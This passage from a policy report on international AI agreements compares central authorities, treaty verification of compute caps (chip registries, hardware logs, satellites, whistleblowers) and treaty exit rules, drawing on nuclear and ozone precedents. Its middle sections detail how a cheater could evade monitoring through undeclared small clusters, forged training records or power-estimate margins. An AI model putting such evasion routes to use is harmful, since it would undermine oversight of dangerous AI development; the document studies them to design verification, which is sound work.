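Supporters of a single authority can fairly reply that it could have a constitution, a limited mandate and courts, rather than run on one president's discretion. American law did set some limits in 2026. Just Security argues that courts would quickly have stopped a compulsory licensing scheme that had no basis in statute, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the export regulations a strained fit for withdrawing a model. But lawsuits often take months, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls after 18 days. OpenAI had received only a request, so it had no order to challenge.

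Monetary policy is a better model for a steady central body. Suppose unemployment is normally 5 per cent, and falls by half a point for each point of inflation above what people expected. If people expect no inflation and the government creates 2 per cent, unemployment falls to 4 per cent. Once people expect 2 per cent, the same inflation leaves unemployment at 5 per cent, so prices rise but unemployment is no lower. Kydland and Prescott therefore wanted simple rules that legislators could change only slowly, for instance with a two-year delay before any change took effect.

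Many countries instead gave the task to an independent central bank with a narrow goal. In May 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, while ministers kept the right to choose the inflation target. Bond investors lowered their inflation forecasts almost at once, so investors can reward a reform much faster than they did after 1688.

The American aviation regulator can suspend an airline's certificate immediately if it believes that safety requires it. But the airline can ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to decide within five days whether there is an emergency. The board then has 60 days to rule on the whole case, and the airline can appeal to a federal court. So even in an emergency, the airline knows who will review the decision and when. AI developers had no comparable public timetable in June 2026.

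These agencies show that a central body can be predictable, but they also depend on people outside them. Turkey's central bank was independent in law too, yet President Erdoğan dismissed three of its governors between July 2019 and March 2021. After the third dismissal, the lira fell by as much as 15 per cent in a day as investors sold it for other currencies. Investors unhappy with a world authority could not move to another jurisdiction. They could refuse to build new data centres, but that would do little to protect the ones they already had.

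### Who could bind a world authority

A constitution for a world AI authority could borrow several of these devices. Its mandate might cover only the gravest dangers, such as models that help people make biological weapons, and the authority would have to publish its tests. Ordinary changes would take effect after a delay, though Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay would probably be too long for AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, which would reduce it to a ninth over two years. The authority would therefore need emergency powers, with an outside body reviewing each use within days.

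The authority might also have to compensate investors when it tightened a rule. In the data-centre example, strict rules cost the developer $12bn. If the authority had to pay this sum, it would no longer tighten the rules for a gain of $2bn, but it would still do so to prevent a disaster that it expected to cost $50bn. The developer could build in either case because it would get its money back. But, as on the flood plain, a company that is sure of compensation has little reason to avoid projects that the authority will probably have to stop.

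Member states could also approve the authority's budget for only a year or two at a time, so that it had to come back regularly for money, as Parliament did with William III. The expiring project Forethought proposes would limit a coalition's power in a similar way.

These limits would mean little unless somebody could enforce them. North and Weingast argue that a constitution lasts only if the main parties have reasons to obey it after they have signed. William III had reason to obey because Parliament gave him enough money to fight France and had already helped to remove two kings. It also helped that the crown had no standing army. North and Weingast think England's history would probably have been very different if the crown had controlled one.

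An authority able to enforce AI rules against the United States and China would need a permanent means of force, such as soldiers, cyberweapons or off switches in other countries' chips. It would be easier to trust if member states kept enough money, chips and weapons to overrule it together. But they would then have the final say, and the authority would in effect be an agency under a treaty.

If the states gave up that power, only checks inside the authority would remain. A world federation could divide its powers as the American constitution does, an arrangement that has lasted more than two centuries. But the federation would depend on officials obeying a court when their superiors told them not to. According to North and Weingast, England's Parliament had an additional safeguard. In 1641 it destroyed the central administrative machinery that kings had used to override property rights,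 and many people had reason to oppose rebuilding it. A world authority would need similar machinery from the start to monitor every large data centre.

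## Can cheating be detected in time?

A treaty between states would also need much of this monitoring, as would a network of authorities that wanted to act against a developer abroad. The monitoring's usefulness depends largely on speed. In the repeated game, the same government stayed honest if its rival responded after one round but cheated if the response took four.

### Why inspectors would count computation

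An AI model is a file, which its developers can easily hide or copy. The chips that produce it are harder to hide, since large-scale training occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also considers tracking electricity, algorithms and data, but electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up almost no space.

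Checking before a dangerous model exists also helps. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The leading open models take up about a terabyte each, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A government that trained a forbidden model and then deleted it could not prove to a rival that no copy survived.

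Inspectors have to confirm both that owners use their known chips as they claim and that no large stock of unknown chips exists. Baker and colleagues note that a cheater will exploit whichever check is weakest. Even excellent monitoring at declared sites therefore helps little if inspectors can't find the undeclared ones.

### What each check would show

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced AI chip and where it is, from the factory to the scrapyard. Inspectors would then visit a random sample. If a country had registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, inspectors who looked for 300 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the country had moved only 100, inspectors would have to look for about 30,000 to have the same chance.

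No international registry of AI chips exists, and if one were created, the chips sold before it began would be the hardest to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think a fuller search might leave about a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, more optimistically estimates that investigators could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Based on Epoch AI's total, that would still leave about 300,000 chips unaccounted for.

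At a declared data centre, inspectors could count the chips, watch the gates and install cameras to make sure nobody removes or alters anything. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think joint monitoring of this kind could be ready in under two years, because fences and cameras are already standard. The main obstacle is permission, since no treaty gives foreign inspectors the right to enter, and governments will be especially reluctant to open military sites. Inspectors would also learn only that the chips are there, not what the chips are computing.

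Records of training runs would help inspectors detect cheating. The developer would hand over its code, its data and intermediate versions of the model, preferably through technology that keeps them confidential. To test whether a declared run happened as described, inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of it on computers they trust and check that the results nearly match. Researchers have worked out such methods in theory, but a dishonest developer might still be able to forge records of work it never did.

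Inspectors also cannot use the records to find a run that the developer left out. To catch one, they would estimate a site's total computation, for example from its power use, and subtract everything the owner had declared. Even a small error in that estimate could hide a large run. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. An error of 1 per cent there could conceal the work of 15,000 H100s, which could reach the draft agreement's cap of 10²⁴ operations in less than a day. Where inspectors can't be certain enough, Scher and colleagues would have the owner switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

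Hardware-based reporting would be more precise. A chip could log its own work and sign the log with a cryptographic key, so that the owner could not alter it unnoticed. Nvidia and other designers already sell chips with some of the necessary features. Some are meant to run only approved system software, and some let two parties run a test without revealing their data to each other. The British government's AI Security Institute has tried the second kind with the American developer Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand a determined state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. If a flaw is in the hardware, the owner may have to replace the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120bn.

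Separate devices could instead tap the cables between chips. Engineers could add some of these to existing machines, but the most revealing would require new hardware around the chips. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre.

All these methods need a declared site and an owner who cooperates. Intelligence agencies can learn about a site without either, and even private researchers can learn a good deal from public sources. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and a model of cooling equipment to estimate the size of a data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100s. But rooftop coolers don't show what the machines inside are doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers have to identify their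 customers.

People inside a project know what it is doing. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 per cent. With a staff of 20, it would be 18 per cent. A government running a secret project would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the true chances are probably lower.

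Whistleblowing needs no new technology. The American securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2bn since 2010. An international scheme could add asylum for informants and their families.

### Checking research as well as training

The draft agreement would restrict some research as well as large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support such restrictions, including search warrants, sting operations and automated code reviews.

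Small experiments are the main difficulty. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. The draft agreement would let anyone own twice that many without declaring them, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every eight-chip cluster.

A cheater would still have trouble using the results of hidden experiments. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the cheater would have to test them with more chips. If those tests ran in a monitored data centre, automated reviewers could search the training code for undisclosed methods. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that known methods don't explain. But a developer who experimented and trained only at hidden sites would escape these checks.

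Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most useful for detecting secret projects. The number of people able to advance frontier AI is plausibly in the thousands or tens of thousands, so a rival might notice if several of the best disappeared from public view. Watching for missing researchers will become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project would then need chips but not experts.

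Inspection powers help only if governments use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. Governments may prefer to limit only what they can check without much intrusion. The negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive verification, according to War on the Rocks. An AI treaty might likewise cap large training runs and leave small experiments unrestricted.

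### Where detection breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping the misuse of chips at monitored sites, making sure new chips go only to those sites, and finding existing chips that their owners have hidden. For each task, they look for the amount of computation below which a method stops working.

They expect the two tasks involving known chips to remain feasible as that amount falls. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to a monitored building, and governments could track every new advanced chip because so few companies make them. Searching for hidden chips stops being feasible much sooner, because a small data centre looks like any other building.

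The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴. If better methods cut the requirement to a third every year, it will fall a hundredfold in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3), and developers could then train the capability without exceeding the cap.

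Epoch AI's latest estimate is much faster. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho guesses that the requirement falls about tenfold a year, which would bring the capability under the cap after two years. Ho gives this as a personal opinion, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold a year, which would put the date anywhere from 14 months to 6.6 years away. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, where Scher and Barnett work, estimates a rate that would bring the date forward to about 13 months away.

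Hidden sites become hard to find even before the cap fails. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s take about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations. The table shows how many chips a cheater would need to finish in those four months as the required number of operations falls.

| Operations needed | H100s for a four-month run | Cooling equipment outside | If the requirement falls threefold a year | If it falls tenfold a year |
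|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size | Today | Today |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | After 2.1 years | After 1 year |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning on a 12-metre container | After 4.2 years | After 2 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite detection fails for data centres with fewer than about 10,000 H100s. They rely on a single open study, in which a classifier recognised every data centre that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. An intelligence agency might do better, but the study concerned data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

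So in this example satellites are at their limit on the first day, years before the capability can be reached with less compute than the cap allows. The dates could come later, because the estimates are for a world where anyone may do AI research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, even a cut to 10 per cent would turn two years into twenty. Progress would probably slow by less, particularly if AI systems did the work in secret. Ho also thinks that some efficiency gains appear mainly in very large runs, in which case a small hidden cluster would benefit less.

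### What nuclear inspectors can measure

The International Atomic Energy Agency has done a similar job for more than half a century. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the agency's inspectors check the declaration. They weigh containers, measure radiation, take samples, and leave seals and cameras so they can tell whether anyone has moved anything. The agency's rough measure of the material needed for a first bomb is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

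The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its detection deadlines on how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into a weapon. Separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium could be made into a weapon within weeks, so the agency aims to detect a diversion within a month. Low-enriched uranium needs much more work, so the deadline is a year.

Before 1991, Iraq evaded this system by not declaring its work on uranium enrichment. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and accounted for the material there. In other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter, Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium. They mainly used giant electromagnets, a method the United States had largely abandoned after the Second World War. The work went on for about nine years. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave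 inspectors much wider access, and they exposed the programme within months with the help of a defector and American intelligence.

Iraq had also planned to cheat with material it had declared. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, it began a crash programme to make one bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors came only about twice a year, so Iraq could hope to finish between visits, but the war stopped the project.

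In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol to close some of these gaps. A state that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its enrichment research, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' notice if they are already on the site, and can wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles. In 1992, such samples had indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea then refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites.

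The Protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021. The agency still depends on others for leads, and Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

Inspectors of AI would have a few advantages over nuclear inspectors. They could repeat part of a training run to test a claim about it, and they could track individual chips from the handful of factories that make them. But computation, unlike nuclear work, leaves no physical residue, so a chip that trained a forbidden model last week looks exactly like one that answered customers' questions. The chips that serve customers can also train the next model, whereas most power reactors run on uranium that is too dilute for a bomb.

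The amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model also changes over time. A bomb needs about as much uranium as it did in 1991, so the agency can keep the same inspection timetable for decades. In the computing example, 10,000 H100s need about four months to train the dangerous model today. If the computing needed falls tenfold a year, the same chips will take 12 days next year and little more than one day the year after. Periodic visits would soon be useless, and inspectors would have to monitor the chips continuously.

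### How long a cheater needs

A single training run may not be enough to win a race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause, one of them six months behind the other. If the weaker country secretly carried on from the start of the pause, it would catch up with the halted leader in 12 months. If it started cheating two years into the pause, it would need less than six months, because its stock of chips would have kept growing. A country six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months if it cheated from the start.

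Gan chose these figures to illustrate the problem, not to forecast. They suggest that a cheater might need about four to twelve months, and the other side must notice and respond within that time. The estimates below are also rough, and they assume that inspectors have access and that the technology works.

| Method | Likely time to notice a breach | Is that soon enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-based reporting | Hours or days | Yes, on chips that have it |
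| Inspectors and power sensors at declared sites | Days or weeks | Yes, unless the run is small enough to hide in the margin of error |
| Repeating parts of recorded runs | Weeks | Usually, if the developer declared the run |
| Chip registry with checks every three months | Up to three months, or longer if the sample misses the gap | Barely, since a four-month run would leave a month to respond |
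| Satellites | Often before the site opens, since the largest take about two years to build | Yes for very large sites, no for small ones |
| Spies and whistleblowers | Weeks to many years | Nobody can know in advance |

The fastest detection methods work only at declared sites, and hardware-based reporting isn't ready. A government that meant to cheat would therefore use undeclared chips at a site too small to attract attention. Its rivals would then depend on spies and whistleblowers, who might warn them in a month or not at all.

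The best remedy may be a thorough search for those chips in a treaty's first months, which could matter more than years of inspections afterwards. If every new chip went straight to a monitored site, a hidden stock could not grow, and its chips would gradually wear out. But with efficiency improving tenfold a year, 10,000 hidden chips could do next year what would take 100,000 today.

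## Can an agreement last while the technology changes?

Efficiency gains help cheaters and also loosen a treaty's own limits. A fixed compute cap permits more capable models every year. Governments that signed to prevent dangerous systems will then want a lower cap, while others may think that safety research has made a higher one acceptable.

### Fixed rules and fixed procedures

Planners can cope with a rule that changes if they know how it changes. A procedure for changing rules sets out who may propose a change, what evidence they need, how many parties must agree, and how long the change takes to come into effect. Similarly, an American electricity subsidy phases out at a set level of emissions. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models at once, followed no published procedure.

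A fixed rule may be enough where the facts change slowly. Nuclear inspectors can work for decades with the same figure for how much plutonium a bomb needs. A fixed limit on AI fits the facts less well every year, so parties that can't amend it have more and more reason to ignore it or leave the agreement. A company with a ten-year plan would probably do better under a limit that changes by known steps every year or two than under one that stays fixed until the treaty collapses.

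The power to amend an agreement is also risky, because members might vote for strict rules once companies have built their data centres. Kydland and Prescott's theory therefore applies to a group of governments as well as to one. A good amendment procedure has to restrict the people who use it, for example by requiring a long delay or a large majority, but not so much that the rules become almost impossible to change.

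### When to loosen a limit

Most proposed limits on AI are meant to end some day, but few proposals explain how. Finke (2026) tries to do so in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed on a compute cap, while a few countries outside the agreement have some ability to build frontier AI. The signatories can't shut down each other's chips, so they comply mainly because a breach would damage their reputations. They would raise the cap in steps, and Finke calls the test for each step a relaxation condition.

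Older treaties offer little guidance on such tests. Finke surveys the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and its successors, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the later treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, the ozone treaties and the Paris Agreement. None specifies real-world conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had served its purpose. Their provisions on ending mainly cover a state that wants to leave early.

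Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, and suggests this order of importance:

1. *Accuracy:* whether meeting the condition means that the danger has really fallen, even if companies with money at stake try to meet it on paper.
2. *Preservation of sovereignty:* whether a government that changes its mind has a plausible way out.
3. *Verifiability:* whether all parties can tell that the condition holds.
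4. *Precedent:* whether something similar has worked in earlier treaties.

Finke grades seven types of condition as follows.

| Limits loosen or end | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, under the agreement's own terms | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| On a fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| When a state cites extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
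| When AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| When states set up one global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| When preparedness has improved enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| On conditions that the parties settle later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Only preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, scores high on accuracy, and it is hard to turn into a test. The parties could appoint a council of experts to judge it, but a government might disagree with the council about how much unemployment matters compared with extinction, or about how cautious to be.

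A technical test can also mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system. They often succeeded on single test cases, but nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people completed the full set within five days. A treaty that raised its cap on the basis of the first result would have raised it too soon.

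Counting incidents is simpler, but anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. If the limits lasted until a global project began, any state whose membership was essential could keep them in force by refusing to join.

Finke therefore recommends that the cap apply from the start, for five years, and that the parties settle the conditions for lifting it later. During those five years, a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties still could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members promised to study the ozone problem and agreed on binding limits only two years later. Finke would impose the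 limits first because AI moves faster.

Under the plan, a company knows who will draft the next rules and, if no party leaves, what the cap will be for five years. The rules for the sixth year are undecided. The plan also favours any party that wants the limits to end, because a major power could reject every proposal and let the agreement lapse. Finke suggests that the parties could let a smaller group approve the conditions, but this would help only if the reluctant power was outside the group and stayed in the agreement anyway.

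A known end date can weaken an agreement long before that date arrives. In the repeated race between two powers, nobody can punish racing in the last round, so both will race in it. The threat to race in the last round then no longer deters cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A high enough chance of renewal prevents this. If a power values the next round 0.9 times as much as the current one, and its rival responds to cheating after one round, it will comply as long as it sees at least a 56 per cent chance, in every round, that the treaty will survive into the next. If developers are confident that the agreement won't be renewed, Finke expects them to spend its last months preparing for a burst of development.

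### What four months' notice is worth

Finke bases the notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a data centre. Finke imagines that a country that hasn't signed, and was far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. To stay ahead, the signatories have to be free of the cap by the time the centre opens. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed construction of any frontier data centre took about four, so Finke chooses a notice period of four months. A government that gave notice when construction began would then be free of the cap by the time the centre could open.

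Koremenos and Nau analysed 86 international agreements in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). By Finke's count, four months is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in those agreements, so most require longer notice. The draft by Scher and colleagues does too, and a departing state would spend a year helping the others make sure that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards.

Finke's calculation protects governments that need to leave quickly, but it leaves out how long everyone else needs to adjust. Four months is one-thirtieth of a company's ten-year plan. Data centres usually take 12 to 18 months to build, so a developer that started one on hearing of a withdrawal would finish it at least eight months after the withdrawal took effect. A defence ministry could do more in four months, such as putting spare chips to work and watching the departing state's data centres more closely.

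The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size and guns of warships, had a two-year notice period, the longest in Finke's survey. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits ended in December 1936. A battleship took about four years to build, so the other navies had about half the time they needed to respond. A four-month notice period would cover a quarter to a third of the time it takes to build a data centre.

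A notice period also does little to help predict whether a treaty will still exist in ten years. Suppose a treaty would collapse if either of two powers left, and each has a 5 per cent chance of giving notice in any year. The chance that neither has given notice after ten years is about 36 per cent, whether the notice period is four months or twelve.

A longer notice period might backfire. A government that believed its survival depended on matching an outsider would be unlikely to wait two years just because a clause required it, and if it broke the treaty instead, the others would get no warning. Finke includes a withdrawal clause only because outsiders might build frontier AI, and would leave it out if none could. Even without the clause, the general law of treaties sometimes lets a party leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw.

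Many investment treaties contain a sunset clause, which protects existing investments for years after a party leaves. Wu (2024) examines 473 investment treaties in *Strategized Exit* and explains that governments designed these clauses to hold capital-importing countries to their obligations. An AI agreement could similarly guarantee that a data centre approved before a withdrawal would keep its licence for ten years. The owner could then plan with more confidence, but the guarantee would not restrain the departing power's military projects.

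### How agreements have ended

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a close precedent for an AI agreement because it limited future technology as well as existing weapons. It had no end date, but either country could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice, arguing that the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". The United States left in June 2002, and Russia responded by abandoning START II, an agreement not yet in force that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The American withdrawal complied with the treaty's terms, but a Russian planner who had relied in 1999 on its unlimited duration would have been wrong within three years.

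North Korea gave far less warning. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, which North Korea gave in March 1993 and suspended a day before the period ran out. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving after all and had to give only the one remaining day of notice. According to Finke, many other members do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in breach of the treaty. The legal dispute has been of little practical help to North Korea's neighbours, since the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

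The negotiators of the Paris Agreement on climate change made leaving slow. No party could give notice during the first three years, and withdrawal then took another year. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it remained a party until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. President Biden brought it back in 107 days later. Trump gave notice again when he returned to office. The three-year bar had expired, so the second withdrawal took only a year and was complete in January 2026.

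The slow exit kept the United States in the agreement through most of Trump's first term, but it could not stop American climate policy from changing, because each country sets its own target and can change course without leaving. Countries that stay may also do little. Finke notes that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their new climate plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

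New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It restricted each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its ten-year term could be extended once, by up to five years, and the two governments used the full extension in 2021. The end date was therefore known five years ahead, but nobody could tell what would replace the limits.

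In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year if the United States did the same (Arms Control Association, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). Trump first called this a good idea, but in January he said, "If it expires, it expires" (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). On the day the treaty expired, he called for a new one and dismissed the old one as "a badly negotiated deal" that was "being grossly violated". The Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026) takes the alleged violation to be Putin's 2023 decision to halt inspections.

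Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that six days after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister promised to stay within its limits as long as the United States did. Negotiators had reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding. But Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned senators that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States if an arms race began.

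In July, *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) still reported no binding limits and no negotiations. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump wants the next treaty to include China, but AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has little reason to accept limits while it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000.

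Defence planners thus traded a binding limit for a conditional promise that either side could drop in a day. Finke's five-year agreement could end the same way, particularly if a country too weak to matter at the start had become a serious competitor by then.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has lasted much better, and its parties have changed its limits many times. It controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and spray cans. The original rules, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes as *Article 2*, required most industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption by 1998–99. The current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* required them to end it by 1996, apart from essential uses. Developing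 countries had until 2010.

The parties made this change through a procedure called adjustment:

1. At least every four years, the parties review the controls with the help of expert panels on science, technology and economics.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
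4. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies them.

A chemical company therefore has about a year's warning of any new limit, and often much more, because the limit may start years later. The parties agreed on one set of adjustments in Quito in early November 2018. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018) notified governments on 21 December, and the changes took effect on 21 June 2019. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from seven meetings. The parties have always agreed on adjustments by consensus, probably in part because a government that held out knew the others could outvote it.

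This procedure covers only chemicals already on the treaty's lists. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties did not add hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that had replaced many CFCs, until 2016. A similar AI treaty could let members lower a compute cap by vote, but they would still need each country's consent to add a rule about research.

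The voting rule would be hard to copy in an AI treaty. Originally, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the largest users more influence. The parties replaced this requirement with the two separate majorities in 1990. Weighting votes by computing power would probably give the United States a veto, because American companies own most of the world's advanced AI chips. The United States and China might refuse to join a treaty that gave every country an equal vote.

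Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and none has left, though any could on a year's notice. A United Nations handbook (2018) reports that the ozone layer is healing and should recover around mid-century.

The procedure explains only part of the agreement's success, because complying was also fairly cheap. Makers of spray cans could switch to hydrocarbon propellants, which cost less than CFCs, and electronics companies found other ways to clean circuit boards. Richer countries paid the agreed extra costs of poorer ones through the Multilateral Fund. In the race between two powers, a cheap substitute reduces what a cheater gains, so a power that expects its rival to hold back has less reason to race.

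Countries that stayed out of the Protocol faced trade restrictions. From 1990 the parties had to ban imports of CFCs from these countries, and from 1993 exports to them as well. A country outside the Protocol could avoid these bans only by showing that it met the same limits. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer suppliers and customers.

Restrictions on chip exports could do for an AI agreement what trade bans did for the Montreal Protocol, but AI has no good counterpart to the substitutes for CFCs in spray cans. A substitute for a dangerous model would have to be equally capable and much safer, and developers don't yet know how to build one reliably. Continuing to make CFCs also gave a country no military advantage over its neighbours. The Protocol is good evidence that states will accept binding changes when they want to remain members, but it provides much less evidence about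 a power that thinks it could win a race by leaving.

### Four ways to move a limit

The designs differ most in what happens when the parties can't agree.

| Design | What a planner can foresee | What stays uncertain | If the parties can't agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date, as in New START | The last day of the limit | Everything after that day | The limit ends |
| Scheduled review, as in the Montreal Protocol | When the limit may move, and the least warning | How far it will move | The limit stays as it is |
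| Automatic adjustment by a formula | How the limit responds to each measurement | The measurements | The limit keeps moving |
| Expert trigger | Who decides, and on what question | When the experts will be satisfied | The experts' decision stands |

An expiry date makes governments more willing to sign, because they know they can get out. It also gives the most power to the party that cares least about the limit, since that party can let it lapse. With a scheduled review, the limit stays as it is unless those who want a change can win agreement for it. That suits investors, but an unchanged cap on AI becomes looser as the technology improves, so deadlock would favour the governments that wanted more development.

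A formula could correct for this by lowering the cap as training methods improve. To keep a cap of 10²⁴ equally strict for five years, the parties would have to lower it to about 4 × 10²¹ if efficiency improves threefold a year, and to 10¹⁹ if it improves tenfold. A timetable based on the wrong one of these rates would leave the cap about 400 times too high or too low after five years.

The parties could tie the cap to measured efficiency instead, but developers would then have a reason to hide their best methods. The formula might also produce a limit that nobody could enforce. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that owners could keep undeclared under Scher and colleagues' draft, could reach a cap of 10¹⁹ operations in about ten minutes.

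Expert triggers work best when the question is narrow. A panel is more credible when it judges whether a model resisted a particular attack than when it judges whether AI is safe. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments make the decisions after experts report to them, which makes the experts' role easier for governments to accept.

An AI agreement could combine these designs. Its cap would stay in place until the parties voted to change it, and experts would report every year, because at the faster rate efficiency could improve 10,000-fold in four years. The treaty could also limit each year's change to a factor of ten in either direction. A developer would then know the range of next year's cap, but the cap in ten years could be almost any size. The safest long-term investment would be a data centre that could also recover its cost by running existing models for customers, because a cap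 on training does not restrict that use.

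## Do AI companies keep promises that no one enforces?

No treaty yet caps the training of AI models, so developers have set most of the limits on the largest training runs themselves. Anyone who plans around such a limit has to guess whether the company will keep to it, since no court would enforce it. Companies have made public promises about AI safety since 2023, so there is some record to judge them by.

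### The record since 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models before release, to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can and can't do. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

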